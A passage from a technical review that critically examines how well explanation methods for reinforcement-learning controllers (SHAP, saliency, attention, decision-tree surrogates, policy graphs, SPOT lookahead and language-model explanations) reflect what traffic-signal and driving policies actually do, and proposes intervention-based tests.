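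The other rule draws the missing input from all recorded states, whatever the known inputs are. If only occupancy is known, the queue is now 1 half the time and −1 half the time, so v(occupancy) falls to 0 and the other three values stay the same. The scores become

φ(queue) = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1
φ(occupancy) = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.

These scores match what the policy computes. But to get them, the method had to run the policy with a queue of −1 and an occupancy of 1, a state that never occurs. We know what the policy does there because we know its formula in this example. A real network would not have been trained on such a state, so its output there may not be sensible.

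*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains what each rule measures. Scores from matching records (conditional Shapley values) measure how the expected output changes once someone has observed an input. Scores from independent filling (interventional Shapley values) measure how the output would change if someone forced the input to a baseline value. In the example, an observer who learns the occupancy can predict exactly what the policy will do, but tampering with the occupancy detector does not change the output.

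The difference matters for verification because conditional scores depend only on what a policy does in states that occur. The table compares three policies that make identical decisions on all recorded traffic.

| What the policy computes | Conditional scores (queue, occupancy) | Interventional scores (queue, occupancy) |
|---|---|---|
| The queue reading | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| The occupancy reading | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 |
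| The average of the two | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

If the queue detector sticks at −1 one morning, these policies will behave differently, and the conditional scores give no warning of it.

Researchers disagree about which rule to use. Janzing and colleagues argue for independent filling because an attribution concerns a program's inputs, not the traffic they describe, and anyone can set those inputs separately. The original justification of SHAP used the conditional rule, but the software approximated it with independent filling, which Janzing and colleagues think is the right method. Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional filling because a network's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret. They add that trained networks tend to use every input a little, so inputs with no effect are rare. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020)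 finds serious problems with both rules. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers another option for people who know which inputs cause which. It divides an input's effect into a direct part and a part that runs through other inputs, as when a growing queue keeps a detector covered and so raises occupancy.

The interventional score has a clear advantage for checking a controller, because an engineer can test what it implies about the network by changing a reading. The objection about impossible states is also weaker on real roads, because detectors fail, and a stuck detector produces the kind of mismatched readings that never occurred in training.

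Each input's conditional scores for an action's probability also average to zero over all the states a policy visits, as Beechey and colleagues prove. A report that averaged these scores over a representative day to find the most important detector would therefore make every detector look unimportant.

### Gradients, perturbations and attention

The calculations behind saliency maps also work on a list of detector readings. Saulières sorts these methods by whether they use gradients, perturbations or attention.

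Gradient saliency measures how steeply the output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. It needs only one pass backwards through the network, but it can miss an input that has already had its full effect. Suppose the score for east–west green rises with the eastern queue up to ten cars and then stays flat. With 14 cars waiting, one car more or less makes no difference, so the gradient is zero, although emptying the queue would lower the score by 10. A method called integrated gradients avoids this by adding up the slopes along a path from a baseline x′ to the current input x:

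attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With an empty queue as the baseline, the queue gets its full 10. As with SHAP, the result depends on the baseline.

Perturbation saliency alters one part of the input and measures how much the output changes. For images, researchers blur a small patch or paint over an object. For a signal controller, they could replace one lane's reading with its average. Changing inputs one at a time fails when one input can substitute for another. If a policy uses whichever of two detectors reads higher, and both read 1, lowering either one changes nothing and both get a score of zero. Shapley values avoid this mistake because they also include the case where both inputs are missing.

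Some networks compute attention weights as part of each decision. The network turns each lane or vehicle into a list of numbers, gives each list a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on the weighted sum. The weights alone don't show how much each input mattered, because an input's contribution to the sum also depends on the numbers in its list. If each list held just one number, lane A with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 would add 0.09 to the sum, while lane B with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 would add 0.5. Later layers may then use or discard any part of the result.

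*Social Attention for Autonomous Decision-Making in Dense Traffic* (2019) shows how people usually interpret these weights. For a simulated driving policy, it draws a line from the car to every other vehicle, thicker where the weight is larger. The lines tend to thicken as vehicles approach. In one scene, the car has stopped at a junction with a large weight on an oncoming vehicle. Once that vehicle begins to turn right, the weight drops and the car accelerates. The turn also changed the vehicle's position and heading, and the network could have responded to those whatever the weight was, even though the scene looks like a driver waiting to see what someone else will do.

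### What the traffic studies checked

Rizzo, Vantini and Chawla (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Explainability for Traffic Signal Control*, used real traffic data to train a policy that chose among 11 phases at a roundabout with signals both at the entries and on the circle. They compared the policy's preferred phases with the actual traffic, assessed how it reacted to current detector readings, and used SHAP to estimate each detector's effect on the chosen phase. They concluded that "it is possible to extract meaningful explanations" from a complex policy.

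Rizzo and colleagues could have tested the SHAP scores by comparing them with their analysis of how the policy itself reacted to detectors. The scores are hard to interpret, however, because the background distribution was left unspecified, an omission that Beechey and colleagues point out. As with the queue of 14 cars, a detector could get a high score against one background and a score of zero against another.

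Schreiber, Ramos and Bazzan (2021), in *Towards Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, applied SHAP to the predictions of a deep Q-network. Their controller improved travel time by 21 per cent and waiting time by 28 per cent compared with fixed timings. These gains, like the crash figures from Interstate 24, do not show that an explanation is correct.

Beechey and colleagues object that SHAP applied to such forecasts explains a prediction and not the controller's behaviour. Suppose heavy traffic on the ring road lowers the forecast for every phase by 50. The ring-road detector gets a large score for each phase, yet it has no effect on which phase the controller chooses. Subtracting the scores for the second-best phase from those for the chosen phase fixes this with little computation. Because Shapley values are linear, the differences show how much each input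 contributed to the chosen phase's lead. In this example, the ring-road detector's score would drop to zero.

Applying SHAP to the number of the chosen action can cause a different mistake. Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control*, used SHAP on a policy that controls how a car speeds up and slows down, where the average of two actions is also a possible action. But the average of signal phases 1 and 4 is phase 2.5, which doesn't exist.

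*MARLens* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presents a visual tool for networks of junctions, each with its own learned controller. The controllers observe queue lengths and choose between north–south and east–west green every ten seconds. The tool uses Shapley values to pick out the inputs that matter to each controller. The team developed it with six experts and evaluated it through three case studies, expert interviews and a user study. People who work with signals evidently found it useful, but this evidence does not show whether the highlighted queues drove the controllers' decisions.

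More recent designs build attention into the controller. *A Structurally Interpretable Hybrid Multi-Head TD3 Framework* (2026) describes its attention mechanism as a source of "diagnostic insight into the decision process". In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (July 2026), Kwesiga, Choudhary and colleagues present a controller that treats each lane as a separate item and computes weights between lanes and phases. In simulation, it produced lower delays than the controllers they compared it with. They write that the weights "align precisely with established traffic engineering principles" and call the design auditable.

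Agreement with engineering principles is evidence that the explanation is plausible. The abstract mentions no experiment that altered a weight, or the traffic behind it, to see whether the choice of phase changed accordingly. The controller also has an action mask, which may account for some of its orderly behaviour, as on Interstate 24.

Jacovi and Goldberg warn against using human judgement to test whether an explanation is faithful, and their warning applies to attributions too. If a controller has learned something foolish, a faithful attribution should look wrong to an engineer, so a method whose output always looked right would be useless for finding bad controllers. Finding out whether an attribution is faithful requires experiments on the policy.

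### The Atari experiments

The best model for such experiments comes from video games. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found the 46 claims in 11 of them. For 40 of the claims, researchers had reasoned backwards from the map to what the agent must have learned. Three claims had further evidence. For one, the researchers had made more maps from additional runs, and for the other two they had changed the image, for instance by adding an object. Some claims could not be tested. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and it is hard to think of an observation that could prove this wrong.

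To make claims testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed pattern: a certain thing is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. A traffic version, whose last part could turn out to be false, might be "The eastern queue has a high score, so the network has learned to compare queues, and it will switch to north–south when the northern queue becomes longer."

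They tried this on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The maps highlighted the score displayed on the screen about as strongly as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to find its way around the board. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number at similar intervals
- fixing it for the whole game
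- starting it at 3,000 and counting down.

They ran 50 samples and followed the first 1,000 steps of each game. All four changes reduced the agent's rewards, usually because it died early, and some did far more harm than others. But the maps hardly changed. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one was statistically significant.

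The maps correctly showed that the displayed score mattered to the agent, but not how it mattered or which changes to it would do harm. A signal engineer with a comparable map would know that the eastern detector has some influence, but not whether a stuck reading would be a minor problem or a serious one.

The driving policy's attention seemed to rise as vehicles came closer. Enemies in Amidar also looked more salient when they were near the player. Atrey and colleagues measured this over 1,000 frames and found correlations between distance and saliency from −0.30 to 0.12 for the five enemies. When they moved the enemies themselves, the correlations shrank to between −0.06 and 0.04. The driving policy may still attend more to closer vehicles, but the pictures alone can't establish that.

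The method carries over to traffic, but the numbers don't, because the experiments covered two games and one type of agent. Later researchers have extended the method in some respects. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier work for examining a few states of a single agent by eye, and measures saliency systematically instead. It also describes a 2021 analysis in which the attention of game-playing agents became more like human gaze as their play improved. That finding is quantitative, but similarity to human gaze is still a form of plausibility.

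*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) treats SHAP scores for language models as correlational until an intervention on the model confirms them. The researchers use a tool that translates the model's internal activity into separate features and back again. They delete or strengthen a feature and observe what the model does. Because the translation itself loses information, they measure all effects against a run that includes the translation but changes no feature. The SHAP scores come from a smaller model that reads the features, but the researchers also measure the behaviour of the language model itself. Both precautions apply to traffic, where the tools for editing a simulation can disturb it and the traffic signal may not show what the network chose.

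### Deletion tests

The most common numerical check on attributions measures how much performance drops when researchers remove the inputs marked as critical. Cheng and colleagues call this fidelity. At a junction, researchers could set the readings from the three highest-scoring detectors to zero and record the extra delay. They may also remove the inputs marked as unimportant, which should make little difference.

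The test's weakness is that "removing" an input again means replacing it with another number. As with the zero queue in a lane that still reads as full, this may create a state that never occurred in training. If the controller then performs badly, the cause may be the strange input and not the loss of information. A poor attribution would pass the test if it happened to pick the inputs where a zero is most disruptive.

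Filling the gap with a realistic value brings back the other problem from the two-detector example. If the tester replaces the queue reading with the value that usually goes with the current occupancy, the replacement equals the original reading, because the detectors always agree. Performance does not drop, so the tester would conclude that the queue reading is unimportant, even though it is the only input the policy uses.

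Retraining the controller without the input would avoid strange states. But as Beechey and colleagues observe, the new policy solves a different problem and need not resemble the original. The test would therefore show whether a junction can be controlled without a queue detector, but it wouldn't show whether the original controller relies on one.

A drop in performance is also an indirect measure of changed behaviour, because a deletion may change many decisions without adding delay if two phases were about equally good. For an explanation of behaviour, the tester should count changed decisions as well as measure delay. It also helps to delete the same number of inputs at random. If that does as much damage as deleting the highest-scoring ones, the attribution has not identified inputs that matter more than the others.

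### A test for a signal controller

Changing the simulated traffic instead of the readings avoids inconsistent inputs. Suppose that, at the junction with 21 inputs, the attribution gives the eastern queue most of the credit for an east–west green. Engineers could save several hundred such moments from different times of day, write down what the attribution predicts for each, and restart the simulator from each moment with the traffic changed.

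| Run | What the engineers change | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing; they save and reload the simulation | Whether reloading alone alters the decision |
| Empty east | They remove the waiting cars from the eastern approach | Whether eastern traffic affects the choice |
| Equal removal | They remove as many cars from another approach | Whether eastern traffic matters more than other traffic |
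| Moving cars | They replace the waiting cars with moving ones, keeping density the same | Whether the queue matters, or only how full the lane is |
| Faulty detector | They change the queue reading but leave the cars alone | What the network does with the number itself |

The run with moving cars separates two readings that normally rise and fall together. The state it uses can occur in real traffic, because a group of cars can approach a junction without stopping. This works only at moderate densities, since cars in a packed lane can't move freely. The faulty-detector run works at any density, but its result describes how the network responds to a fault. If the two runs disagree, the engineers should report both results.

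Atrey and colleagues call edits that change more than intended "fat-hand" interventions. Removing cars from the eastern approach also removes their accumulated waiting time and may free a junction upstream. The engineers should therefore compare all 21 readings before and after each edit, not just the eastern ones.

For each run, they record the probability or forecast for every phase, the phase the network picks, and the phase the signals show after any mask or guard. If the probability of east–west green falls from 0.7 to 0.6 when the eastern approach is empty, the attribution has some support, even if the light stays the same. If the probability stays at 0.7, the attribution has failed for that moment.

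To score the attribution as a whole, the engineers compare its ranking of the approaches with their ranking by measured effect. They do the same for a random ranking and for a ranking by queue length, which anyone could make by looking at a traffic camera. If the attribution predicts the effects no better than queue length does, the operator has learned nothing new from it. Repeating the test on several controllers trained in the same way would show whether the result reflects the attribution method or a peculiarity of one network.

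These runs test a single decision. Continuing each one for ten minutes with identical arrivals would show whether a changed choice also changed the delay. It would also capture later developments that attributions for a single moment miss, as Gozlan and Goldman show with their lookahead method, SPOT.

None of this requires a city's cooperation. The public code for Schreiber and colleagues' work, ramos-ai's *Explainable DeepRL Traffic Lights*, trains signal controllers in CityFlow, an open traffic simulator, and includes a ready-made configuration for a road network in Jinan. It depends on old software, including a 2019 version of TensorFlow, so the first task would be to get it running again.

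## Explanations that imitate the controller or sample its future

A surrogate is a small controller that takes an observation and returns an action, so it describes all of the policy's decisions, whereas an attribution describes one at a time. A surrogate is easy to test by running it on the same states as the policy and counting how often the two agree. However, the usual agreement score can be high even for a surrogate that is wrong in most of the situations people ask about.

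### Fitting a surrogate

Engineers start by recording what the policy observes and what it does. For the Interstate 24 policy, each record would hold the five inputs and the speed limit the network picked. Engineers may then simplify the inputs, for instance by replacing a speed of 43 mph with the word "slow". Finally, they fit a simple model to the records.

This model is often a decision tree. The fitting program tries every input and every threshold, and keeps the split that best separates the actions. Suppose 900 of 1,000 records have a limit of 70. A split at 50 mph might put 880 records on the fast side, nearly all of them 70s, and 120 on the slow side, with a mixture of limits. The program then splits each side again until the groups are nearly uniform or the tree reaches a maximum size. This produces rules such as "if traffic is faster than 50 mph and the downstream limit is at least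 60, show 70".

Simplifying the states makes the rules shorter, but it also limits how well any surrogate can do. Suppose a surrogate for a junction only distinguishes short queues from long ones. In 100 recorded states with the same description, the network chose east–west 60 times and north–south 40 times, depending on the exact number of cars. The surrogate has to give the same answer for all 100, so it can match at most 60 of them. For a whole set of records,

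highest possible fidelity = Σ P(b) × maxₐ P(a | b)

The sum runs over all descriptions b. P(b) is the share of states with description b, and P(a | b) is the share of those states in which the policy chose action a.

Some surrogates give probabilities instead of a single action, and here would report 60 per cent east–west and 40 per cent north–south. A reader might conclude that the controller is undecided, although it may follow a fixed rule with no randomness.

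### What a fidelity score hides

Fidelity is a simple average:

F = (1 / |S|) × Σ 1[π̂(s) = π(s)]

S is the set of recorded states, π is the policy and π̂ is the surrogate. The term in the sum is 1 when π and π̂ choose the same action in state s, and 0 otherwise.

If 90 per cent of the recorded decisions are 70 mph, a surrogate that always predicts 70 mph has a fidelity of 0.9. But it never predicts a reduced limit, and reduced limits are the decisions that most need explaining. A surrogate that matched 810 of 900 decisions of 70 mph and 90 of 100 reduced limits would also have a fidelity of 0.9.

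It helps to compare the score with that of a trivial rival. If B is the rival's fidelity, then

(F − B) / (1 − B)

is the share of the remaining gap that the surrogate closes. The surrogate that always answers 70 gets 0, and one with a fidelity of 0.98 gets 0.8. By the same calculation, the Hangzhou rule of Xie and colleagues, with its fidelity of 0.93, closes about 63 per cent of the gap left by MaxPressure at 0.81.

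Researchers can also report agreement separately for each action. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) does this for surrogates made of logical rules, in tasks that include a road intersection. For a speed limit policy, separate figures for the five limits would expose the surrogate that always outputs 70.

This imbalance is sometimes extreme. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fitted surrogates to policies for video games. One policy for Ms. Pac-Man chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so its decision tree always gave that action and matched the policy perfectly. Qian and colleagues rightly call this result uninformative.

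Even a surrogate with very high fidelity makes many errors when the controller decides as often as the one on Interstate 24. Over the 34 million decisions that Zhang and colleagues counted, a surrogate with 98 per cent fidelity would have differed from the policy about 680,000 times, or roughly 3,700 times a day. If all these errors fell within four hours of heavy traffic each day, the surrogate would get more than 11 per cent of its predictions wrong during those hours.

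Such clustering is likely because a fitting program reduces total error more by correcting fifty common states than five rare ones, so a tree of limited size uses its splits on ordinary traffic. Rare states also provide few examples for placing a threshold. On a clear road, the right limit is 70 mph over a wide range of traffic speeds, but near the end of a queue, a difference of a few miles per hour can change it.

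### Whose states the score covers

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) defines fidelity for reinforcement learning as accuracy on a test set of states not used in fitting. In mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill, the paper's tree matched the policy in 81.3 per cent of test states, compared with 78.6 per cent for a tree from a standard method. Separate test states show whether a tree has merely memorised its examples, but if they come from the same traffic as the examples, they can't show how well the tree matches the controller in other traffic.

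Engineers could fit a surrogate to half of the one-morning public recording from Interstate 24 and get an excellent score on the other half, but still know little about how the surrogate performs in snow, with a broken sensor or after a crash. Veronese and colleagues similarly complain that summaries built from limited recordings usually come with no way to tell how well they apply to new situations.

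Scores can fall sharply when conditions change. In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) built graphs to explain an agent that steers towards a goal and avoids obstacles. In normal operation, the graphs predicted 63.4 per cent of the agent's actions over about 2,000 time steps. When the researchers forced harmful actions on the agent at an attack rate of 50 per cent, graphs of the attacked agent predicted only 42.8 per cent. Some of this fall must come from the forced actions, which would make any agent harder to predict. But someone who had seen only the first score would have trusted the method too much when the agent was under attack.

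When the surrogate takes control, its first mistake also makes further mistakes more likely, because it leads to a state the policy might never have reached, where the surrogate has had no examples to learn from. VIPER, a method for replacing a network with a decision tree, addresses this by also training the tree on the actions the network would choose in states the tree reaches.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a decision tree to imitate a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. Given the same recorded states, the tree's output rose and fell with the network's, although in steps. But when the tree controlled the cart, it switched rapidly between strong pushes in opposite directions, while the network had made fine adjustments. A tree that sets speed limits, with a threshold at 45 mph, could similarly make a sign switch rapidly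 between limits whenever traffic hovered around that speed.

### Fidelity and performance can point in opposite directions

Two related methods show how researchers currently report fidelity. SILVER starts from Shapley values like those in SHAP. It groups recorded states with similar values, looks for states on the boundary between two groups, and fits a simple formula to them. The original version handled only tasks with two actions and inferred each boundary state's action from the groups on either side. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) extended it to more actions by taking each boundary state's action from the policy.

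This gives the surrogate correct examples, but very few. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which make 36 pairs, and each pair has one boundary state. A surrogate fitted to those 36 states has to represent everything the policy does in 1,000 games. ReShap drops the selection and fits its surrogates to every state the policy visited.

Both papers found, as Xie and colleagues did, that fidelity was a poor guide to performance. Each row of the table pairs one surrogate with the policy it imitates.

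| Source and game | Surrogate | Fidelity | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and Zhao, Ms. Pac-Man | Logistic regression | 82.9% | Low |
| Qian and Zhao, Road Runner | Decision tree | 54.7% | Slightly better than the policy |
| Qian and colleagues, Lunar Lander | Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% of the policy's return |
| Qian and colleagues, Lunar Lander | Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% of the policy's return |

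The Lunar Lander surrogates imitate the same DQN, which must land a spacecraft gently. The tree agreed with the DQN more often but landed much worse, presumably because a few of its mistakes were serious. Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one.

That is sensible for replacing the network but much less so for understanding it. A surrogate that earns nearly twice the network's return must act differently from the network, so an engineer who studied the logistic regression to find out why the network lands badly would be studying a different policy that lands better.

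To keep the explanations readable, Qian and colleagues print each tree only down to its third level, but they report fidelity and return only for the full tree, so the reader has no score for the printed rules. In the Atari games, the rules also refer to 16 unnamed quantities that a network extracts from the screen, as in "F13 is at most 0.81".

In ReShap's user study, 50 people worked out which action a decision tree would choose and rated how much they trusted the tree. This tests whether people can follow a tree, and a tree unrelated to the policy could score just as well.

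*Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had already proposed reporting several measures together: the share of matching actions, the difference between the two controllers' value functions, average performance with its margin of error, and the number of adjustable parameters in the surrogate. For a signal controller, this would show whether a surrogate shortened delays by choosing different phases from the original controller.

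### Policy graphs and the test by substitution

A policy graph is a surrogate whose nodes are simplified states and whose arrows are actions. Each arrow is labelled with the probability that the policy takes that action and points to the state that results. At a junction, the action "green for east–west" might lead from "long queue in the east, short queue in the north" to "short queue in both".

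*Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs* (Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao, 2021) tested such graphs on cart-pole, another task in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The controller observes the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and speed. A run succeeds if the pole stays up for 200 steps.

The graph was built from 2,000 runs of a trained agent, with every state translated into statements such as "the pole is falling left" and "the cart is near the middle". It can be used to answer three kinds of question: what the agent will do in a given state, when it takes a given action, and why it did not take another action. For the last kind, the program finds similar states in which the agent prefers the other action and reports how they differ from the state in question.

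Earlier researchers had validated such answers by comparing them with sentences written by experts. Climent and colleagues objected that an answer can make sense to a person yet have no connection to the agent's behaviour. They proposed testing the explanation by substituting it for the agent. At every step, the program looks up the current state in the graph and carries out the action the agent took most often in that state.

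The first graph used ten statements about the cart and pole, and when it controlled the cart, the pole often fell or the cart ran off the track. Climent and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned to handle a situation the ten statements could not describe, in which the pole leans to one side but stays steady because the cart is moving with it. They added two statements, "stuck left" and "stuck right", and the new graph worked. As printed, the new statements apply only when the pole's speed is exactly zero, so the software presumably treats very small speeds as zero.

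The experts' method could easily have missed this fault, because every answer from the first graph might have sounded reasonable. A signal controller's graph could have a similar fault if, for example, it had no statement for "a group of cars will arrive in ten seconds", because it would then merge states in which a good controller behaves quite differently.

Climent and colleagues then compared five ways of choosing each push, using 105 agents with different amounts of training.

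| Who chooses each push | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| The trained agent | 78.65% |
| The graph | 78.16% |
| The agent or the graph, at random | 72.95% |
| The agent or a random push, at random | 5.54% |
| Random pushes only | 0.00% |

The mixtures test whether the graph's actions are compatible with the agent's. If the graph often worked against the agent, switching between them should make the pole fall. The fourth row shows that the agent cannot compensate when half of its pushes are random. So the graph had captured something useful about balancing the pole.

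It is less clear that the graph had captured how this agent balances a pole, because random pushes are a weak comparison. A hand-written rule that pushes the cart in the direction the pole leans might also mix well with the agent, even though nobody derived it from the agent. A stricter test would include such a rule, just as a test of a signal surrogate should include MaxPressure.

Nearly equal success rates also don't show that the agent and the graph succeed in the same runs. If their successes were independent, at the rates in the table, they would have the same result in only about 66 per cent of runs. Climent and colleagues looked for such differences by comparing how far the cart moved under each controller in the same scenarios. The correlation was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement, and 0.55 for the movement of the pole. Two controllers can keep a pole upright with quite different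 pushes, much as two signal controllers can produce the same average delay but make different drivers wait.

The graphs even did better than some of the agents they were meant to explain, succeeding in more than 80 per cent of runs for agents with 10,000 to 40,000 training steps, while the agents themselves succeeded in fewer. Climent and colleagues take this as a sign that the graphs generalise well, but a graph that succeeds where the agent fails can't explain the failure. Climent and colleagues conclude that the method gives a rough account of the agent's general behaviour and may be wrong about particular moments.

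For a signal controller, engineers could run the test in a simulator, using identical arrivals for the network, the graph and a mixture of the two. They would record delay and how often the graph chooses a different phase than the network would in the same state. Any action mask should apply to all three, because a strict mask could make a poor graph look good.

### Intentions inferred from recorded drives

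Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, applied policy graphs to cars. They used 830 drives of about 20 seconds each from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. They described each moment with eleven features, such as the car's speed, its position in the lane and whether a pedestrian is ahead, and sorted the car's movements into actions such as braking or turning left.

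They then added a list of possible goals, which they call desires. Each desire consists of a set of states and a set of actions that fulfil it in those states. For "let a pedestrian cross", the states are those in which the car is moving and has a crosswalk and a pedestrian in front of it, and the actions are braking and stopping. The list also contains unsafe desires, such as ignoring a stop sign.

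The intention to fulfil a desire d from a state s is the total probability of all paths through the graph that start at s and fulfil d:

I_d(s) = Σ P(path)

Suppose 80 per cent of the recorded moves from one state lead to a crosswalk with a pedestrian, and the car brakes there 90 per cent of the time. If no other path fulfils the desire, the intention value is 0.9 at the crosswalk and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 in the earlier state. Montese and colleagues attribute an intention to the car when the intention value reaches 0.5.

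With this threshold, they could attribute at least one intention to the car 75.7 per cent of the time, and according to the graph, an attributed intention had a 92.0 per cent probability of being fulfilled. They present the first figure as a measure of how interpretable the behaviour is and the second as a measure of how reliable the explanations are.

Both figures depend heavily on the definitions. The most common desire is lane keeping, which applies when the car is moving forward in its lane and has no turn coming up. Going straight, accelerating and braking all fulfil it, so almost any ordinary driving counts as a success. The 92.0 per cent also comes from the graph's own probabilities, and the threshold rules out values below 50 per cent. A stronger test would build the graph from some of the drives and count how often its intentions come true in the others.

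Another problem was that the nuScenes maps show where traffic lights are but not their colour, so Montese and colleagues treated every light as red. The graph then gave a probability of 83.6 per cent that the car would fulfil its intention to brake or stop at a light. In the remaining 16.4 per cent, the light was probably green, but a car running a red light would look the same in the graph.

In one scene, the car began to move into the lane on its left well before the graph showed an intention to do so. Montese and colleagues traced the delay to the map, which lacked part of a lane divider present on the real road. They found the error by comparing the explanation with the recorded scene.

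Later in the same scene, another vehicle cut in and the car braked. The explanation from the graph was that braking furthered a lane change to the left, with a 20 per cent chance of raising that intention by 0.008. The list of desires did not include avoiding a collision. As with the missing statements for the cart-pole, the method could only select from reasons its designers had supplied.

It is also uncertain whose behaviour the graph describes. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) collected the data for *nuScenes* with two Renault Zoe cars in Boston and Singapore. They describe the vehicle as autonomous and approved for testing on public roads, but their description of the drives does not state whether a person or software was driving. The graph may therefore describe human driving, possibly by several people with different habits, or the driving of software as it was when *nuScenes*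 appeared in 2019. Nothing in the data shows that the driver was a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

Caesar and colleagues picked 1,000 scenes by hand because they showed something interesting, such as construction sites, jaywalkers or rare vehicles, so the percentages don't describe an average day of driving. Cars keep right in Boston and left in Singapore, but none of the eleven features in the graph records the city. A left turn that crosses oncoming traffic in Boston can therefore end up in the same node as a left turn in Singapore that doesn't.

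The graph can explain only how two cars moved in selected short scenes, in terms of goals that researchers wrote down in advance. This can help find odd behaviour or faults in the data. To explain a particular driving policy, engineers would need recordings in which that policy was known to be in control, and then a test such as substitution.

### Sampling the controller's next moves

Policy graphs summarise past behaviour. SPOT, which Gozlan and Goldman presented in August 2026, instead builds a tree of possible futures from the current state. It draws 100 actions at random, using the policy's own probabilities. If 60 of them give green to east–west traffic and 40 to north–south, it creates two branches labelled 60 and 40. A simulator then works out the state that follows each action, and SPOT repeats the procedure from that state, to a depth of three decisions.

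The controller chooses among four phases at each decision, so the three-level tree contains at most 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 future states. Each decision covers five seconds, so the tree ends 15 seconds ahead. It accounts for anything later only through the value function.

The program picks two paths. One follows the most frequent action at every level. The other starts with the second most frequent action and follows the most frequent one after that. The program compares how rewards, queues and forecasts develop along the two paths, then gives the operator a recommendation of TRUST, WATCH or INTERVENE.

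The comparison oddly applies the same threshold to quantities with different units. To count as even small, a change must be at least 20 per cent of the value function's initial forecast. If that forecast were −10, the change would have to be at least 2. The policy's confidence is a probability, which can never change by more than 1, so it would always appear flat.

Gozlan and Goldman prove that if the policy has a single most probable action, that action becomes the most frequent one in the tree as the number of draws grows. When all four phases are almost equally probable, the tree's first choice differs from the policy's about 75 per cent of the time. The proof covers only the choice of action, not whether the simulated traffic and the recommendation are right. The earlier *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (2021) also built trees by simulating a policy forward, and its experiments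 in a simple grid world did measure how closely the trees matched the policy.

For a value-based controller, the softmax conversion can distort the tree. Take two phases with values of 1.0 and 0.9:

P(first) = e^1.0 / (e^1.0 + e^0.9) = 2.718 / 5.178 = 52.5%

The other 47.5 per cent of the tree's draws go to the second phase, which a controller taking the best action will never choose.

Random sampling can even rank the wrong phase first. With 100 draws at these probabilities, the second phase is drawn more often about 27 per cent of the time, and the two tie about 7 per cent of the time. If the probabilities were this close at all three levels of the tree and the program broke ties at random, its "most likely" path would match the controller's real choices only about a third of the time.

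The same mismatch exists in the traffic case study, whose controller always takes the most probable phase. For such a controller, the program could follow the top choice at each level without sampling and show the other branches as alternatives the operator might prefer.

At step 122, while the stationary vehicle blocked the northbound lane outside the detectors' range, SPOT recommended INTERVENE and identified another phase expected to reduce waiting. SHAP scores for the same step did not indicate a problem. Gozlan and Goldman take this as evidence that looking ahead reveals problems that attributions miss.

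The tree could pick up the effects of the blockage only because the simulator contained the stationary vehicle. On a real street, a simulator would have to start from what the detectors report, and in this scenario they report an open lane. Unless the operator learned of the vehicle from a camera or a phone call, the simulated cars would drive through the spot where it stood.

The timing also leaves some doubt about whether the blockage prompted the warning. The vehicle stopped at step 120 and the warning came at step 122, ten seconds later, when few cars can have queued behind it. At step 172 the lane was still blocked, but the recommendation was TRUST. Both recommendations may have been right, since a blocked lane does not make every phase a bad choice. A run of the same traffic without the stationary vehicle would show whether the warning was related to the blockage.

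Engineers could also compare each path SPOT predicts with the three phases the controller goes on to choose, which requires only a log. They could test its recommendations by saving the simulation at each INTERVENE, continuing it once with the controller's phase and once with the suggested one, and comparing total waiting time after ten minutes. They should do the same for a sample of TRUST recommendations, because operators rely on those too. Gozlan and Goldman plan user studies, which would show whether operators act on the advice but not how often it is right.

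## Explanations given in words

When an engineer asks why a light turned green, a language model may answer in plain sentences. Sometimes the model is describing another policy's decision and had no part in it. In other cases the language model is itself the controller and wrote its reasons before acting. Either explanation may be accurate or inaccurate, but the controller's own text may also be one of the causes of the action. Engineers can test this by changing the text and checking whether the action changes.

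### A language model that describes another policy

Kim and colleagues tested fluent explanations in the game Crafter and found that most of the predictions that followed from the explanations were false. Their paper proposes a remedy called FAX. A language model drafts an explanation using tools such as SHAP, splits the draft into separate claims, and records the evidence for each. Claims that rest only on SHAP scores or on the model's general knowledge must pass a test on the policy. To test a claim, the language model can edit the game state and run the policy again, or search for an edit that makes the policy act differently. It can make up to three such calls per claim.

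Suppose a draft contains the claim that the policy is making a stone pickaxe so that it can gather iron. The language model removes the iron from the state and reruns the policy. If the policy still makes the pickaxe, FAX deletes or rewrites the claim. FAX keeps claims that pass, and it either omits claims with an unclear result or words them as uncertain.

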